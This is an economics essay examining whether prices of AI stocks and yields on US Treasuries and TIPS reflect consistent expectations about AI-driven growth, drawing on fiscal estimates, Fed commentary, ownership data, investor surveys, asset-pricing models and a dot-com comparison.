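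Small changes in growth can have large effects on the budget. Suppose a government collects $100 in taxes and spends $95 before interest, which leaves $5 to pay its lenders. If growth raises tax revenue by 5% and spending stays the same, the surplus doubles to $10. Kung and colleagues, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI save the U.S. fiscal situation?* (2026), estimate that an extra percentage point of productivity growth would raise the fundamental value of US debt by 108%, and that a point less would lower it by 87%.

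The gain from faster growth is larger than the loss from an equal slowdown, so uncertainty about growth is itself valuable. Kung and colleagues estimate that uncertainty of half a percentage point in either direction is worth about $0.7 trillion, or roughly 2% of the federal debt held by the public. They compare Treasuries to an option on AI's success.

A government bond pays only what the government promised, however large the budget surplus becomes. Voters would probably claim much of any extra money through tax cuts or new spending. A larger surplus helps bond investors mainly by making default or high inflation less likely. TIPS already protect their owners against inflation, so better public finances should lower TIPS yields by less than ordinary Treasury yields.

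In Wachter and Wachter's rough estimate, two extra points of growth a year for thirty years would reduce government debt from about 120% of GDP to 65%, if deficits before interest stayed constant. The lower default risk could take 20–40 basis points off Treasury yields. With γ at 1, however, two points of growth would raise the safe rate by two points, so safer debt would offset only a tenth to a fifth of the rise. If risky booms had already limited the rise to half a point, safer debt might keep the Treasury yield almost unchanged.

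Even that effect depends on spending restraint. In the earlier example, if spending also grew by 5%, the surplus would rise only from $5 to $5.25. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) study several combinations of faster growth, job losses and greater inequality. In World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, they conclude that much of the projected budget improvement relies on policymakers spending differently than they have in the past.

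The disruption AI causes could also be expensive. A study by economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve, reported by Bove (2026), found that AI could reduce US deficits by $2.2 trillion by 2036 but that its side effects could cancel more than half of the savings. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab also expect limited benefits under current tax policies, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). If AI shifts income from wages to investors, the government may collect less from each dollar of growth, because it taxes much investment income more lightly than wages.

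The bond manager PIMCO argues that AI may lower the natural rate over the medium term even if it raises growth, because public finances could improve and worried households could save more. PIMCO has a commercial interest in persuading clients to buy bonds, but its argument shows how several modest effects could add up. The price of insurance against a US default, covered in a later section on AI news, is a more direct test of the fiscal part of the argument.

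### Investment demand and the Federal Reserve

Many investors blame data-center borrowing for the 2026 rise in yields. TMGM's *Fed: AI, rates and volatility* quotes Rabobank analysts as saying that Fed Governor Michael Barr also expects strong business investment to increase the demand for capital, while household saving may fall. Both changes would raise the natural rate.

The investment is already large enough to matter. Wachter and Wachter calculate that five companies' capital spending will rise from 0.6% of US GDP in 2022 to 2.4% in 2026 and about 3.4% in 2027. The 2026 amount equals about 14% of all US private fixed investment, although some of the money goes to projects abroad. The economist Tyler Cowen considers it plausible that artificial general intelligence would raise investment by 5% of GDP or more over a fairly short period, and that saving could not keep up.

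*How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), an article for the Minneapolis Fed, finds that weaker housing investment is, for now, offsetting the upward pressure on interest rates from data centers. Some of that weakness may result from high interest rates, which make mortgages more expensive. If so, weak housing investment limits the rise in yields, but it doesn't show that AI has little effect on them.

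Kevin Warsh, the Fed chair, emphasizes the opposite effect. According to Blockworks, he calls AI "structurally disinflationary" and expects it to reduce the cost of almost everything. In *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates*, Krugman describes Warsh and other officials as reasoning that higher productivity lowers costs, which reduces inflation and allows the Fed to cut rates. Krugman accepts that AI could reduce production costs, but not that this justifies cutting rates now. Dudley (2026), in *AI Is No Excuse for the Fed to Cut Interest Rates*, doubted that most of the Fed's rate-setting committee would agree with Warsh.

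Lower inflation would not necessarily mean lower real yields. If AI reduces inflation by one percentage point and the Fed cuts its interest rate by the same amount, the real rate is unchanged. The Fed could lower the real rate by cutting further, but keeping short-term real rates one point lower for three years would take only about 0.3 points off a ten-year yield and 0.1 off a 30-year yield.

Warsh's long-run view is also compatible with higher rates today. He expects AI investment to increase measured prices over the next year, before any savings arrive, and the Fed raised rates in September.

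Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, thinks the right policy depends on whether people see the productivity boom coming. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) explains this using the internet boom. In 1995, productivity was accelerating but few people had noticed, so the Fed had more room to keep rates low. By 1999, everyone knew about the boom and stock prices reflected it. When people expect to be richer, they start spending before the economy can produce more, which adds to inflation and calls for higher rates.

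High AI share prices suggest that 2026 is closer to 1999, at least in what investors expect. Horwich reports that consumers are already spending more because their wealth has grown. That spending raises interest rates even if the share prices turn out to be too high, because shareholders can spend their gains before they know whether AI will deliver the profits.

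## Do stock and bond investors hold different beliefs about AI?

AI stocks and government bonds may reflect different expectations because different buyers set their prices. Investors who are excited about AI buy shares in chipmakers, while central banks and pension funds buy Treasuries for reasons that have little to do with technology.

Economists call two markets segmented if different groups of investors set prices in each and too little money moves between the markets to make those prices consistent. Having different owners is not enough, because if AI enthusiasts could bet against bonds cheaply and safely, they would keep doing so until yields reflected their views too. This explanation also requires investors to disagree about AI, whereas in models such as Maresca's they agree about AI but gain unequally from it.

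In the earlier example of a possible AI boom after year 10, AI stocks gain 181% if stock buyers see a 50% chance of the boom. If bond buyers see only a 10% chance, the 30-year real yield is 2.8%, instead of the 4.3% that the stock buyers' beliefs would imply. A bond that pays $100 in thirty years then sells for $43, though the stock buyers think it is worth about $28. They would sell it for $43, but many of them don't own one.

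### Who owns Treasuries?

The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* lists the owners of about $29 trillion of marketable Treasuries at the end of March 2026.

| Owner | Holdings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign investors | $9.3 trillion | 32% |
| Federal Reserve | $4.0 trillion | 14% |
| Money market funds | $3.4 trillion | 12% |
| US households, including many hedge funds | $3.0 trillion | 10% |
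| Mutual funds and exchange-traded funds | $2.5 trillion | 9% |
| Banks and credit unions | $2.0 trillion | 7% |
| State and local governments | $1.6 trillion | 5% |
| Pension funds | $1.2 trillion | 4% |
| Insurers | $0.6 trillion | 2% |
| Others | $1.3 trillion | 5% |

The total includes Treasury bills, which mature within a year, so their owners don't need an opinion about growth in 2040. Without bills, foreign holders own about 35% of the total and the Fed owns about 16%.

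Many of these owners would hold Treasuries whatever they thought about AI. The Fed buys them to carry out monetary policy, foreign central banks keep them as reserves, and traders pledge them as collateral. The Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee, a group of bankers and investors who advise the US government, says in its presentation *Trends in demand for US Treasury securities* (2026) that how Treasuries compare with other investments matters more once these basic needs are met.

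Pension funds and insurers own only about 6% of Treasuries. They probably own a much larger share of the longest bonds, because they have promised to make payments decades from now. But the committee expects less new demand from traditional pension plans, which have largely finished moving into bonds to reduce their risk.

TIPS have a narrower set of buyers. In *Inflation and TIPS*, Schrager reports that foreigners owned 43% of the TIPS market in June 2021, compared with 38% of the ordinary Treasury bond market. Newsquawk's *Auction History* says 30-year TIPS auctions rely on fewer buyers than comparable auctions of ordinary bonds. The Treasury offered $8 billion of 30-year TIPS in August 2026, less than a hundredth of what Nvidia gained in market value on one day in November.

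Investors also buy inflation-linked bonds for reasons unrelated to growth. Boermans (2026) used detailed bond portfolio data to show that pension funds hold more of these bonds than one would expect, while insurers hold less, since most of what insurers owe does not rise with inflation. Evidence from the announcement of a regulatory reform suggests that rules may also affect demand. A pension fund that must hold assets to match its inflation-linked obligations may buy TIPS at a 3% yield even if its managers expect an AI boom.

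### Who owns AI stocks?

The official statistics do not track AI stocks separately. But AI-exposed companies make up so much of the US stock market that almost anyone with a broad US stock fund owns them, so the owners of US stocks are a reasonable guide to who owns AI stocks.

American households are by far the largest group. In early 2026, they held $64.8 trillion of stocks, directly or through funds and retirement accounts, and $12.2 trillion of debt securities (Federal Reserve, 2026). Stocks made up 45.8% of their financial assets, up from 43.1% a year earlier (FRED, *Households and Nonprofit Organizations; Directly and Indirectly Held Corporate Equities*, 2026).

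Foreigners owned 34% of Treasuries in June 2025 but only 18% of US stocks, according to the US Treasury's *Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Securities* (2026). Foreign governments and central banks held about 14% of Treasuries and 2% of stocks. Together with the Fed, which owns no stocks, they hold more than a quarter of Treasuries. These official institutions hardly take part in the stock market, so their demand can lower yields without directly raising AI share prices.

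But official buyers are becoming less important. Their share of foreign-owned Treasuries fell from 59% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. Schwab Asset Management's *Who Owns Treasury Bonds* calculates that price-sensitive private investors hold 60% of the Treasury market, up from 37% in 2014. That increase probably overstates the change in behavior, because it counts pension funds, insurers and money market funds as price-sensitive even though many have limited freedom to leave the bond market. Still, if buyers who ignored price were the main reason for low yields, their influence should be fading.

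### How separate buyers could produce separate prices

Vayanos and Vila (2021), in *A Preferred-Habitat Model of the Term Structure of Interest Rates*, model investors who want bonds of a particular maturity. A pension fund might want only 30-year bonds and a money market fund only short ones. If nobody else traded, the yield at each maturity would depend only on supply and demand for that maturity. Arbitrageurs, such as hedge funds and bank trading desks, link these yields by buying bonds at maturities where yields are high and selling them where yields are low.

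The arbitrageurs dislike risk, so they stop trading when the expected profit no longer justifies the risk of loss. Long yields therefore react too little to news about short-term rates many years ahead. For example, even if arbitrageurs expected an AI boom to push short-term real rates to 10% in the 2030s, they might sell too few long bonds for today's yields to fully reflect that. But the model covers only bonds, divided by maturity, so it can explain why yields react too little but not why stock buyers would be more optimistic.

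In the stock market, limited trading can have the opposite effect and make prices move a lot. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) estimates that each dollar investors move from bonds into stocks raises the stock market's total value by about five dollars. Many funds must keep a fixed proportion of their money in stocks, and other investors rarely change theirs, so when new buyers arrive, prices have to rise a long way before enough owners will sell.

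If the estimate is right, enthusiasts who moved $1 trillion into stocks would raise the total value of shares by about $5 trillion. Economists dispute the size of the effect, and share prices can also rise on good news without any money moving. But a multiplier well below five would still let a minority of investors strongly influence the prices of AI stocks.

Disagreement can raise prices too. Miller (1977), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion*, starts from the fact that pessimists can avoid a stock but can bet against it only by selling it short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later. Suppose investors' valuations of a share range evenly from $50 to $150, and there are enough shares for one investor in five to own one. Without short selling, the most optimistic fifth buy them all and the price is $130, although the average valuation is $100.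 If valuations narrow to between $80 and $120, the price falls to $112 with no change in the average.

Investors may even pay more than they think a share is worth, because they can later sell it to someone more optimistic (Harrison and Kreps, 1978). An investor who values a share at $100, but sees an even chance of selling it for $120 next year, might pay up to $110. In *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (2003), Scheinkman and Xiong trace disagreements about a share's value to investors who trust their own information too much.

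Miller's reasoning can extend to both markets. People who expect an AI boom value chip stocks most and end up owning them, while those who doubt it value long-term bonds most and end up owning those. The doubters value bonds more because they expect to be poorer in 2050 than the optimists do. This one disagreement can both raise stock prices and lower bond yields, even though the average investor's beliefs would justify neither price.

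The extension works only if betting against the current price is difficult. Large investors can sell both Nvidia shares and Treasuries short fairly cheaply, but many don't because their funds' rules forbid it or because they could lose more than they can afford before the price moves their way.

### What investors say they expect

If different beliefs explain the puzzle, stock investors should expect much faster growth than bond yields imply. The closest test is BCG's *Investor Perspectives Series* (2026). In June, the consulting firm asked 151 US investors, whose firms manage about $10 trillion, how AI would affect the economy and the stock market over the next two years.

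| Expected effect of AI | Moderately positive | Strongly positive | Positive minus negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 60% | 17% | +70 points |
| Stock market performance | 50% | 27% | +63 points |
| Companies' profit margins | 56% | 15% | +59 points |
| Wages and household income | 23% | 4% | −3 points |

Of the investors, 77% expected AI to help growth, and the same share expected it to help stocks. More of them expected a strong effect on stocks than on growth, where most expected a moderate effect. An investor with these views could own AI stocks and also accept a 3% real yield, so stock and bond investors need not hold different beliefs about AI.

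But the investors in the survey may not be the ones who set AI share prices. Of those surveyed, 56% said the market was too optimistic about AI and 9% said it was too pessimistic. Two-thirds considered the S&P 500 overvalued. On average, respondents expected stocks to return 6.2% a year over the next three years and inflation to be around 3.3%, for a real return of just under 3%. That was barely more than 30-year TIPS offered in May. If professionals expect so little extra return for the risk of owning stocks, more optimistic buyers may be supporting the price, as in Miller's argument. Professionals may also keep stocks they consider expensive because their clients compare them with an index that contains those stocks.

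Vanguard, a large fund manager, has made similar forecasts. It saw a roughly 60% chance of sustained US growth of about 3% a year, according to MyChesCo's *Vanguard Warns AI Boom May Lift Economy but Leave Stock Investors Exposed*. In June 2026 it said growth could reach that rate as early as 2027 (Grace-Curran, 2026, *Vanguard flags faster US economic expansion on AI*). Yet Vanguard expected US stocks to return only 4–5% a year over ten years, about the same as the 3.8–4.8% it expected from US bonds.

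Vanguard's growth forecast would not require unusual yields. With γ at 1, impatience at 1% and growth of 1.5% in the other 40% of cases, the forecast implies a ten-year real yield of about 3.4%, less than half a percentage point above the actual yield of 2.95% in early December. Growth of 10% or 30% would imply a far larger gap.

Experts on AI and economics, as a group, do not seem to expect explosive growth either. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a March 2026 study described in Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, surveyed economists, AI insiders and professional forecasters. Their answers fell between the extremes of public debate, in which some people predict 30% annual growth and others mass unemployment. The AI researchers in San Francisco who expect far more dramatic change may be right, but they do not control enough money to set the yield on Treasuries.

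Bank of America's monthly surveys of fund managers give a better idea of how quickly opinions change. In February 2026, managers' expectations of an economic "boom" were the highest in four years, according to Baxter's *Why fund managers are uber bullish despite AI concerns* (2026). In the survey, "boom" meant above-average growth, which is far short of transformative AI. By October, 45% of managers expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42% did not, according to *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报”* (2026) from 金融界, a Chinese financial news site.

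These managers watch both markets. In September, a third of them named an uncontrolled surge in bond yields as the biggest tail risk (an unlikely but very damaging event), according to Investment Week's *Fund managers view spike in bond yields as biggest tail risk* (2026). By November only 13% did, while 34% named an AI bubble, up from 23% in October, according to *Bank of America* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

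Fund managers also move money between stocks and bonds. In October, the share of managers who held more technology stocks than their benchmark exceeded the share who held less by 37 percentage points. *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (John, 2026) reports that this gap fell to 12 points in November, the largest monthly drop since 2006. The managers moved toward bonds over the same month.

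Yet the ten-year real yield rose during the November sell-off. If these managers had been setting bond prices, their purchases should have pushed the yield down. Evidently other investors, or news about interest rates, had a larger effect on the yield. The 169 managers in the November survey control only $461 billion, so they could not have moved the Treasury market alone.

None of these surveys measures how likely investors think explosive growth is, or compares people who buy TIPS with people who buy chip stocks. The results make a large difference in beliefs among professional investors look unlikely, but they can't rule out a smaller one, or a difference between professionals and everyone else.

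### Why AI news might reach stocks first

Professional investors earn their living by finding companies that will do better than others expect. An analyst who correctly predicts Nvidia's next quarterly profit can show clients the result within three months, but clients would have to wait until 2038 to check a forecast that economic growth will reach 10% that year, and the analyst may have retired by then.

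A reader commenting on the 2023 appendix by Chow and colleagues makes a similar argument about existential risk. Clients reward quantitative analysts for picking stocks that go up, but nobody pays them to find out whether the world has a 1% or a 10% chance of ending. Few financial advisers would tell clients to stop saving and spend their money while they can. The commenter therefore expects stock prices to reflect information about companies more reliably than interest rates reflect information about humanity's future.

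The argument works better for extinction than for growth. Bond investors have good reason to care about growth because it affects the Fed's future interest rates and the government's finances. In 2026, economists at Barclays and several Fed officials were publicly discussing whether AI would raise the natural rate of interest. Bond investors may misjudge the answer, but by then they almost certainly knew about the question, which they might have missed in January 2023.

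People who do believe in transformative AI also have a reason to choose stocks. In the example at the start of this section, an investor who sees a 50% chance of a boom when market prices imply 10% would think AI stocks worth about twice their price and the bond worth 36% less than its price. The potential gain is much larger in stocks, and buying them, unlike shorting the bond, doesn't require borrowing anything.

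Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, started a hedge fund based on the belief that artificial general intelligence would arrive soon. By October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, according to Sharon Goldman's *As AI bubble warnings mount, a 23-year-old’s $1.5 billion hedge fund* (2025). One of the fund's investors recalled Aschenbrenner's plan to "express investment ideas in the most liquid markets in the world." The Treasury market is one of these, but Goldman describes investors with such convictions putting money into chips, data centers and hedge funds. Even if the whole fund had bet against Treasuries, it would have been far too small to affect yields much.

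### Why other investors might not close the gap

Large asset managers and hedge funds trade in both markets, which counts against the idea that stock and bond investors hold different beliefs about AI. Chow and colleagues add that real interest rates affect the price of every asset, so if rates were badly wrong, investors would be passing up large profits.

However, investors can own both assets without comparing the beliefs behind them. A retirement fund that keeps 60% of its money in stocks and 40% in bonds owns both whatever their prices imply about AI. An index fund buys Treasuries because they are in its index, and the Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee notes that Treasuries now make up 46% of the main index of US bonds.

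Hedge funds are better placed to act on a disagreement. Wolf Street's *The Largest Foreign Holders of US Treasury Securities and the “Basis Trade”* (2026) estimates that funds registered in the Cayman Islands, many of them American, hold nearly $2 trillion of Treasuries, compared with $443 billion in the official figures. But hedge funds use many of their Treasuries for the basis trade, in which they buy a bond and sell a futures contract on it. Gains and losses from changing yields mostly cancel out, and the funds profit from the small price difference between the bond and the futures contract. A fund can hold billions in Treasuries this way without any opinion about economic growth.

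A fund that bet on higher real yields could wait a long time for its profit. Suppose its managers are certain that the correct yield on a thirty-year bond is 5%, while the market yield is 3%. They short a bond that pays $100 once, at the end of its term. If the market yield rose to 5% immediately, the bond's price would fall from $41 to $23, or 44%.

If investors took ten years to change their minds, the bond would have only twenty years left. Its price would then be 32% lower than at a 3% yield, so the fund would gain about 3% a year. A fee of 1.5% a year for borrowing the bond would take nearly half of that gain. If the yield fell by a point first, the bond's price would rise by about a third, and the fund might have to close the position at a loss even though its managers were right about AI.

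Such setbacks are common because many other forces move yields, as the long fall in real yields after 2007 showed. A fund that bets on AI through interest rates is also betting on inflation, the federal deficit and the next Fed chair.

The bet is also less attractive to people who fear extinction, because it pays only if other investors recognize the danger while there is still time to spend the money.

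These obstacles can sustain a modest mispricing for years, but they are less able to sustain a very large one. If many investors became confident that growth would reach 10% within a few years, owners of long-term bonds could sell them without having to short anything, and households and companies could borrow more against their future income. Both would push yields up. A gap in beliefs could therefore plausibly hold yields down by a percentage point or so, but it is much harder to see how yields could stay low if confidence in an imminent boom were widespread.

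## Do AI stock prices exceed what expected profits justify?

Investors can have good reasons to pay a lot for an AI company whose most likely profits are modest. Its shares might pay off just when investors lose income to AI, or a small chance of extremely fast growth might greatly raise the shares' average value. Investors may also be paying too much.

### AI stocks as insurance

People who fear losing income to AI have a reason to own the companies that would gain from it. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Andrew Chen of the Federal Reserve Board calculates how much this motive could add to share prices. The model has a typical household, which owns public stocks and depends on wages, and a group of AI owners, who hold founders' stakes and other private shares. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI that makes the economy much richer but leaves the household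 poorer.

The household values stocks by the same rule as the investor in the earlier derivation, except that its own consumption, c, replaces the whole economy's:

P₀ = β E[(c₁/c₀)^(−γ) (P₁ + D₁)]

Here P₁ and D₁ are next year's price and dividend. In Chen's main example, γ is 4. A singularity raises total consumption by half but halves the household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. An extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to the household as before (0.75 to the power −4).

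AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32% in an economy that is 50% larger, so their dividends also rise 3.2-fold. Those dividends are worth about ten times as much to the household as before. Other companies' dividends rise by only 20% and are worth about 3.8 times as much.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Price/dividend, AI stocks | Price/dividend, other stocks |
|---|---|---|
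| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1%, if one singularity in five causes extinction | 20.5 | 12.0 |

If a singularity has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI stocks cost twice as much per dollar of dividends as other stocks. Nearly all of the difference is what the household pays to insure against losing its share of the economy in a singularity. If it kept that share, it would be richer afterward and value an extra dollar only a fifth as much. AI stocks would then cost about 9.1 times their dividends, barely more than the 8.8 times for other stocks.

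The premium exists only because markets are incomplete, meaning that the household can't buy the private shares that gain the most from a singularity. If it could, it would share in the boom and have little reason to pay extra for public AI stocks. Some of those gains will go to companies that don't exist yet, a point Chen takes from Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas (2012). Other private companies are going public. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) notes that SpaceX, partly an AI company, had recently made the largest initial public offering in history, and that investors expected OpenAI and Anthropic to follow. If demand for insurance contributes much to AI stock prices, such offerings should reduce the premium on the AI stocks that people can already buy.

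The paper states that AI generated it. Chen wrote the preface and an outline of the model, and agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced most of the rest. Chen says in the preface that the agents overlooked relevant research and that one proposition, about when households would want to block AI development, is incorrect as written. Neither problem affects the price ratios, which follow from the model's equations.

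The fear that makes AI stocks valuable also makes people want safe assets, so the model applies to bonds too. In Chen's example, a 1% chance of a singularity lowers the safe real rate by about 2.4 percentage points, from 12.8% to 10.4%, which is still far above any real yield in 2026. To get the rate down to 3%, the household would have to value the future more than the present, and AI stocks would then have no finite price. The same motive can raise AI stock prices and lower yields, but we can't use the table to estimate the size of the actual premium.

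AI stocks are also rather weak insurance against a singularity. In the 1% case, their price rises about 2.4-fold when a singularity arrives, so someone with $10,000 in them gains about $14,000 once. A worker who spent $60,000 a year and must now spend a quarter less loses $15,000 every year. The people with enough AI stock to protect themselves are mostly wealthy and depend less on wages.

### How uncertainty raises prices

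Under the earlier formula, a company with steady growth is worth 1/(k − g) times next year's profit, where k is the discount rate and g is the growth rate. At a discount rate of 10% and growth of 5%, the multiple is 20. If growth is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, the average is still 5%, but the company is worth 12.5 times its profit in one case and 50 times in the other. The average of those multiples is about 31, so uncertainty alone raises the fair price by more than half.

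Uncertainty about growth raises expected profits. Steady growth of 5% a year would multiply profits by 4.3 after thirty years. If growth were equally likely to be 2% or 8%, profits would multiply by either 1.8 or 10.1, an average of 5.9. An analyst who used a single forecast of 5% would therefore underestimate expected profits and conclude that the stock was overpriced.

In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, Pastor and Veronesi (2004) used this effect to defend share prices at the height of the dot-com boom. When the technology-heavy Nasdaq index peaked on 10 March 2000, its companies were worth 8.55 times their book value (the accounting value of their assets minus debts). Pastor and Veronesi assumed an equity premium of 3%, profitability three percentage points above that of companies on the older exchanges, and an average of twenty years before competition eliminated the extra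 profits. With no uncertainty about long-run profitability, their model gave a ratio of 4.87. Adding uncertainty with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points raised the ratio to its actual level.

Pastor and Veronesi then checked whether that much uncertainty was plausible. In their model, uncertain companies have volatile share prices because news changes investors' estimates of growth far into the future. The uncertainty needed to match the Nasdaq's price implied volatility of about 47% a year, and actual volatility was between 41% and 47%. Without uncertainty, the model predicted only about 25%. The match is close, but a speculative mania would also make prices volatile, and they don't try to rule one out. They also had trouble matching the prices of Amazon and Priceline, which were losing a lot of money.

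The effect depends heavily on how long the difference in growth lasts. If the company in the first example grew at 2% or 8% for only twenty years and at 5% after that, the average multiple would be 21.7, so uncertainty would add 8% to the price instead of 56%. Pastor and Veronesi get a larger effect partly because competition arrives at random in their model. With a 5% chance of arriving each year, competition has an 8% chance of taking more than fifty years to arrive.

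Uncertainty about future profits could explain much of the gap between AI stocks' market values and central forecasts. Goldman Sachs' baseline for future AI profits was worth about $9 trillion, a third of the $27 trillion that AI-related companies had gained in value. If investors saw a one-in-four chance that the profits would be worth $80 trillion and otherwise expected $9 trillion, they would pay about $27 trillion. Profits that large might require an economic boom, but a one-in-four chance of a boom can't raise the 30-year yield by more than about one percentage point. Uncertainty about which companies will succeed need not affect yields at all.

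A fairly priced stock can also crash. If investors in the first example learn that growth will be 2%, the multiple falls from 31 to 12.5 and they lose 60%. If they learn that growth will be close to 5%, the multiple falls to 20. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) draws on this research to predict that the price-to-earnings ratios of AI-linked stocks will decline as AI's economic importance becomes clearer. The US market as a whole did become cheaper relative to quarterly profits between October 2025 and October 2026, but higher real yields could also explain that.

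Higher yields hurt stocks with uncertain growth more than stocks with certain growth. If the discount rate rises by one percentage point, the multiple for a company with certain growth of 5% falls 17%, from 20 to 16.7. The multiple for the company with uncertain growth falls 29%, from 31 to 22.

### When would stock prices contradict bond yields?

Stock and bond prices contradict each other only if no single set of beliefs about growth, profits and risk could justify both. Large rents, a modest chance of a boom and demand for insurance are all compatible with high AI share prices and a 3% real yield. To contradict that yield, share prices would have to be so high that only confidence in explosive growth could justify them.

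High price-earnings multiples are weak evidence that AI stocks cost more than expected profits justify. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* reports that in early October 2025 the median AI stock cost 31 times its forecast earnings for the next year, compared with 19 times for the S&P 500. Suppose investors use a discount rate of 7.5%, companies can pay out all their profits, and those profits grow by 2% a year after the first decade. A multiple of 19 then requires profits to grow by about 2.6% a year during that decade. A multiple of 31 requires about 9% a year, which would raise profits about 2.4-fold in ten years. That is demanding, especially for companies that must keep reinvesting their profits, but analysts expected technology profits to rise by 65% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

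The returns that investors expect are better evidence of overpricing. The investors in BCG's survey, like Vanguard, expected US stocks to earn little more than bonds. People who expect so little reward for the risk of owning stocks should want to own fewer of them. In Chen's model, low expected returns don't imply overpricing, because households accept a lower return on AI stocks than on safe bonds in exchange for protection. But two-thirds of the investors in BCG's survey called the S&P 500 overvalued, which they would be unlikely to do if they valued stocks as insurance.

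### Central banks' warnings and the reply from earnings

The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2025* (2025) warned that prices of risky assets were well above fundamentals, according to valuation models. Fortune (2025) reported that the Bank of England was also worried that month about how little US companies earned relative to their share prices.

By July 2026, the Bank of England was worried about more than AI companies. It compares stocks with bonds by subtracting the real yield on bonds from the earnings yield on stocks, which is the inverse of their cyclically adjusted price-earnings multiple. For example, a multiple of 40 gives an earnings yield of 2.5%, half a percentage point above a real bond yield of 2%. For the S&P 500, this gap was shrinking toward levels last seen in the dot-com years. Even without the 30 stocks most affected by AI, it was around its lowest since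 2007, so optimism about AI can't be the only reason US stocks are expensive.

The usual reply is that profits have grown almost as fast as prices. In January, the IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026) estimated that US stocks were only about half as overvalued as in the dot-com boom. Multiples had risen less this time because companies were earning more. In April, the IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) noted that surging profits in many sectors had supported the earlier rally.

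If anything, analysts' earnings forecasts for 2026 were too low. The Bank of Canada's *Financial markets* cites forecasts that S&P 500 earnings would grow by 17% over the year, but earnings grew by more than 25% in each of the first two quarters. This growth is good evidence that AI companies already make real profits, but weaker evidence about the distant profits that make up most of a share's value. The Bank of England found that the S&P 500 also looked expensive relative to forecasts of earnings three years ahead, so investors were paying for profits beyond the next few years.

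Some current profits also depend on money that AI companies invest in or lend to one another. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an IMF review of 14 such deals since 2023. Companies provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, and received commitments for $1.4 trillion of future revenue in return. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on chips that cost $5 billion to make. The chipmaker reports a $5 billion profit. If investors expect that profit every year and pay 25 times earnings, the chipmaker's market value rises by $125 billion, even though no outside customer has paid for anything yet.

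The deal may still be sensible, because the developer might use the chips to build a product that millions of people buy. But until that happens, outsiders can't easily tell how much demand there is. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) raises this problem and says current valuations depend on very ambitious expectations for AI companies' earnings.

The autumn sell-off didn't settle whether AI stocks are overpriced. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes repeated swings in expected AI earnings and still lists the valuations of risky assets as a concern. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, warned that investors might be paying for gains that come late or never, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026). At a discount rate of 7.5%, a five-year delay alone reduces the present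 value of future profits by 30%, so investors could be right about AI's eventual profits and still have overpaid. Caballero's model allows for the same outcome, since AI capital is overvalued for a while but the economy keeps the data centers.

### The dot-com boom

The dot-com boom is a useful comparison because the US government started selling inflation-protected bonds (TIPS) in 1997, so we can see what both stock and bond investors expected of an earlier technological revolution. The S&P 500's cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio peaked at 44 during the dot-com boom and was just under 40 during the AI boom, according to Edison Group's *Edison explains*.

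Real yields were much higher in 2000 than in 2026. On the day the Nasdaq peaked, ordinary Treasuries with terms of one to twenty years yielded between 6.2% and 6.6%. Subtracting the 2–3% inflation that Pastor and Veronesi assume gives a real yield of roughly 3.2–4.6%. TIPS yields were toward the top of that range. The ten-year TIPS that the Treasury first sold in January 2000 paid 4.25% interest, a rate the Treasury sets at or just below the auction yield.

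| | Dot-com boom | AI boom |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclically adjusted multiple of the S&P 500 | 44 | About 40 |
| Earnings yield | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Ten-year real yield | About 4.3% (January 2000) | 2.95% (December 2026) |
| Earnings yield minus real yield | About −2.0 points | About −0.4 points |
| Value of US stocks relative to US output (IMF) | 132% (2001) | 226% (January 2026) |

The AI column is based on the assumption that the multiple was still about 40 in December 2026. If so, stocks were far more expensive relative to bonds in 2000 than they are now. They are more expensive now relative to the economy, although the 2001 figure comes from after the crash began. The IMF highlights the ratio of stock values to the economy because even a moderate fall in share prices would now destroy a lot of wealth compared with people's incomes.

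In 2000, the stock and bond markets were both priced for rapid growth. With γ at 1 and impatience at 1%, a real yield of 4.25% implies expected growth of about 3.25% a year for a decade. That probably overstates the growth bond investors expected, since the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates and TIPS were new and hard to trade, both of which push yields up. But government borrowing can't explain the high yields, because the US government was running a budget surplus. Stock analysts expected long-term earnings growth to average 28.8% a year at Nasdaq companies, enough to raise profits more than twelvefold in a decade, and 15.1% a year at companies on the older exchanges.

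Investors in both markets turned out to be too optimistic. The US economy grew by a little under 2% a year over the next ten years, a period that included the financial crisis. By October 2002 the Nasdaq had fallen by 78%, to its August 1996 level. The S&P 500 ended 2009 about 24% lower than it ended 1999, excluding dividends. Real yields also fell, with the ten-year yield averaging about 2.1% from 2003 to 2007.

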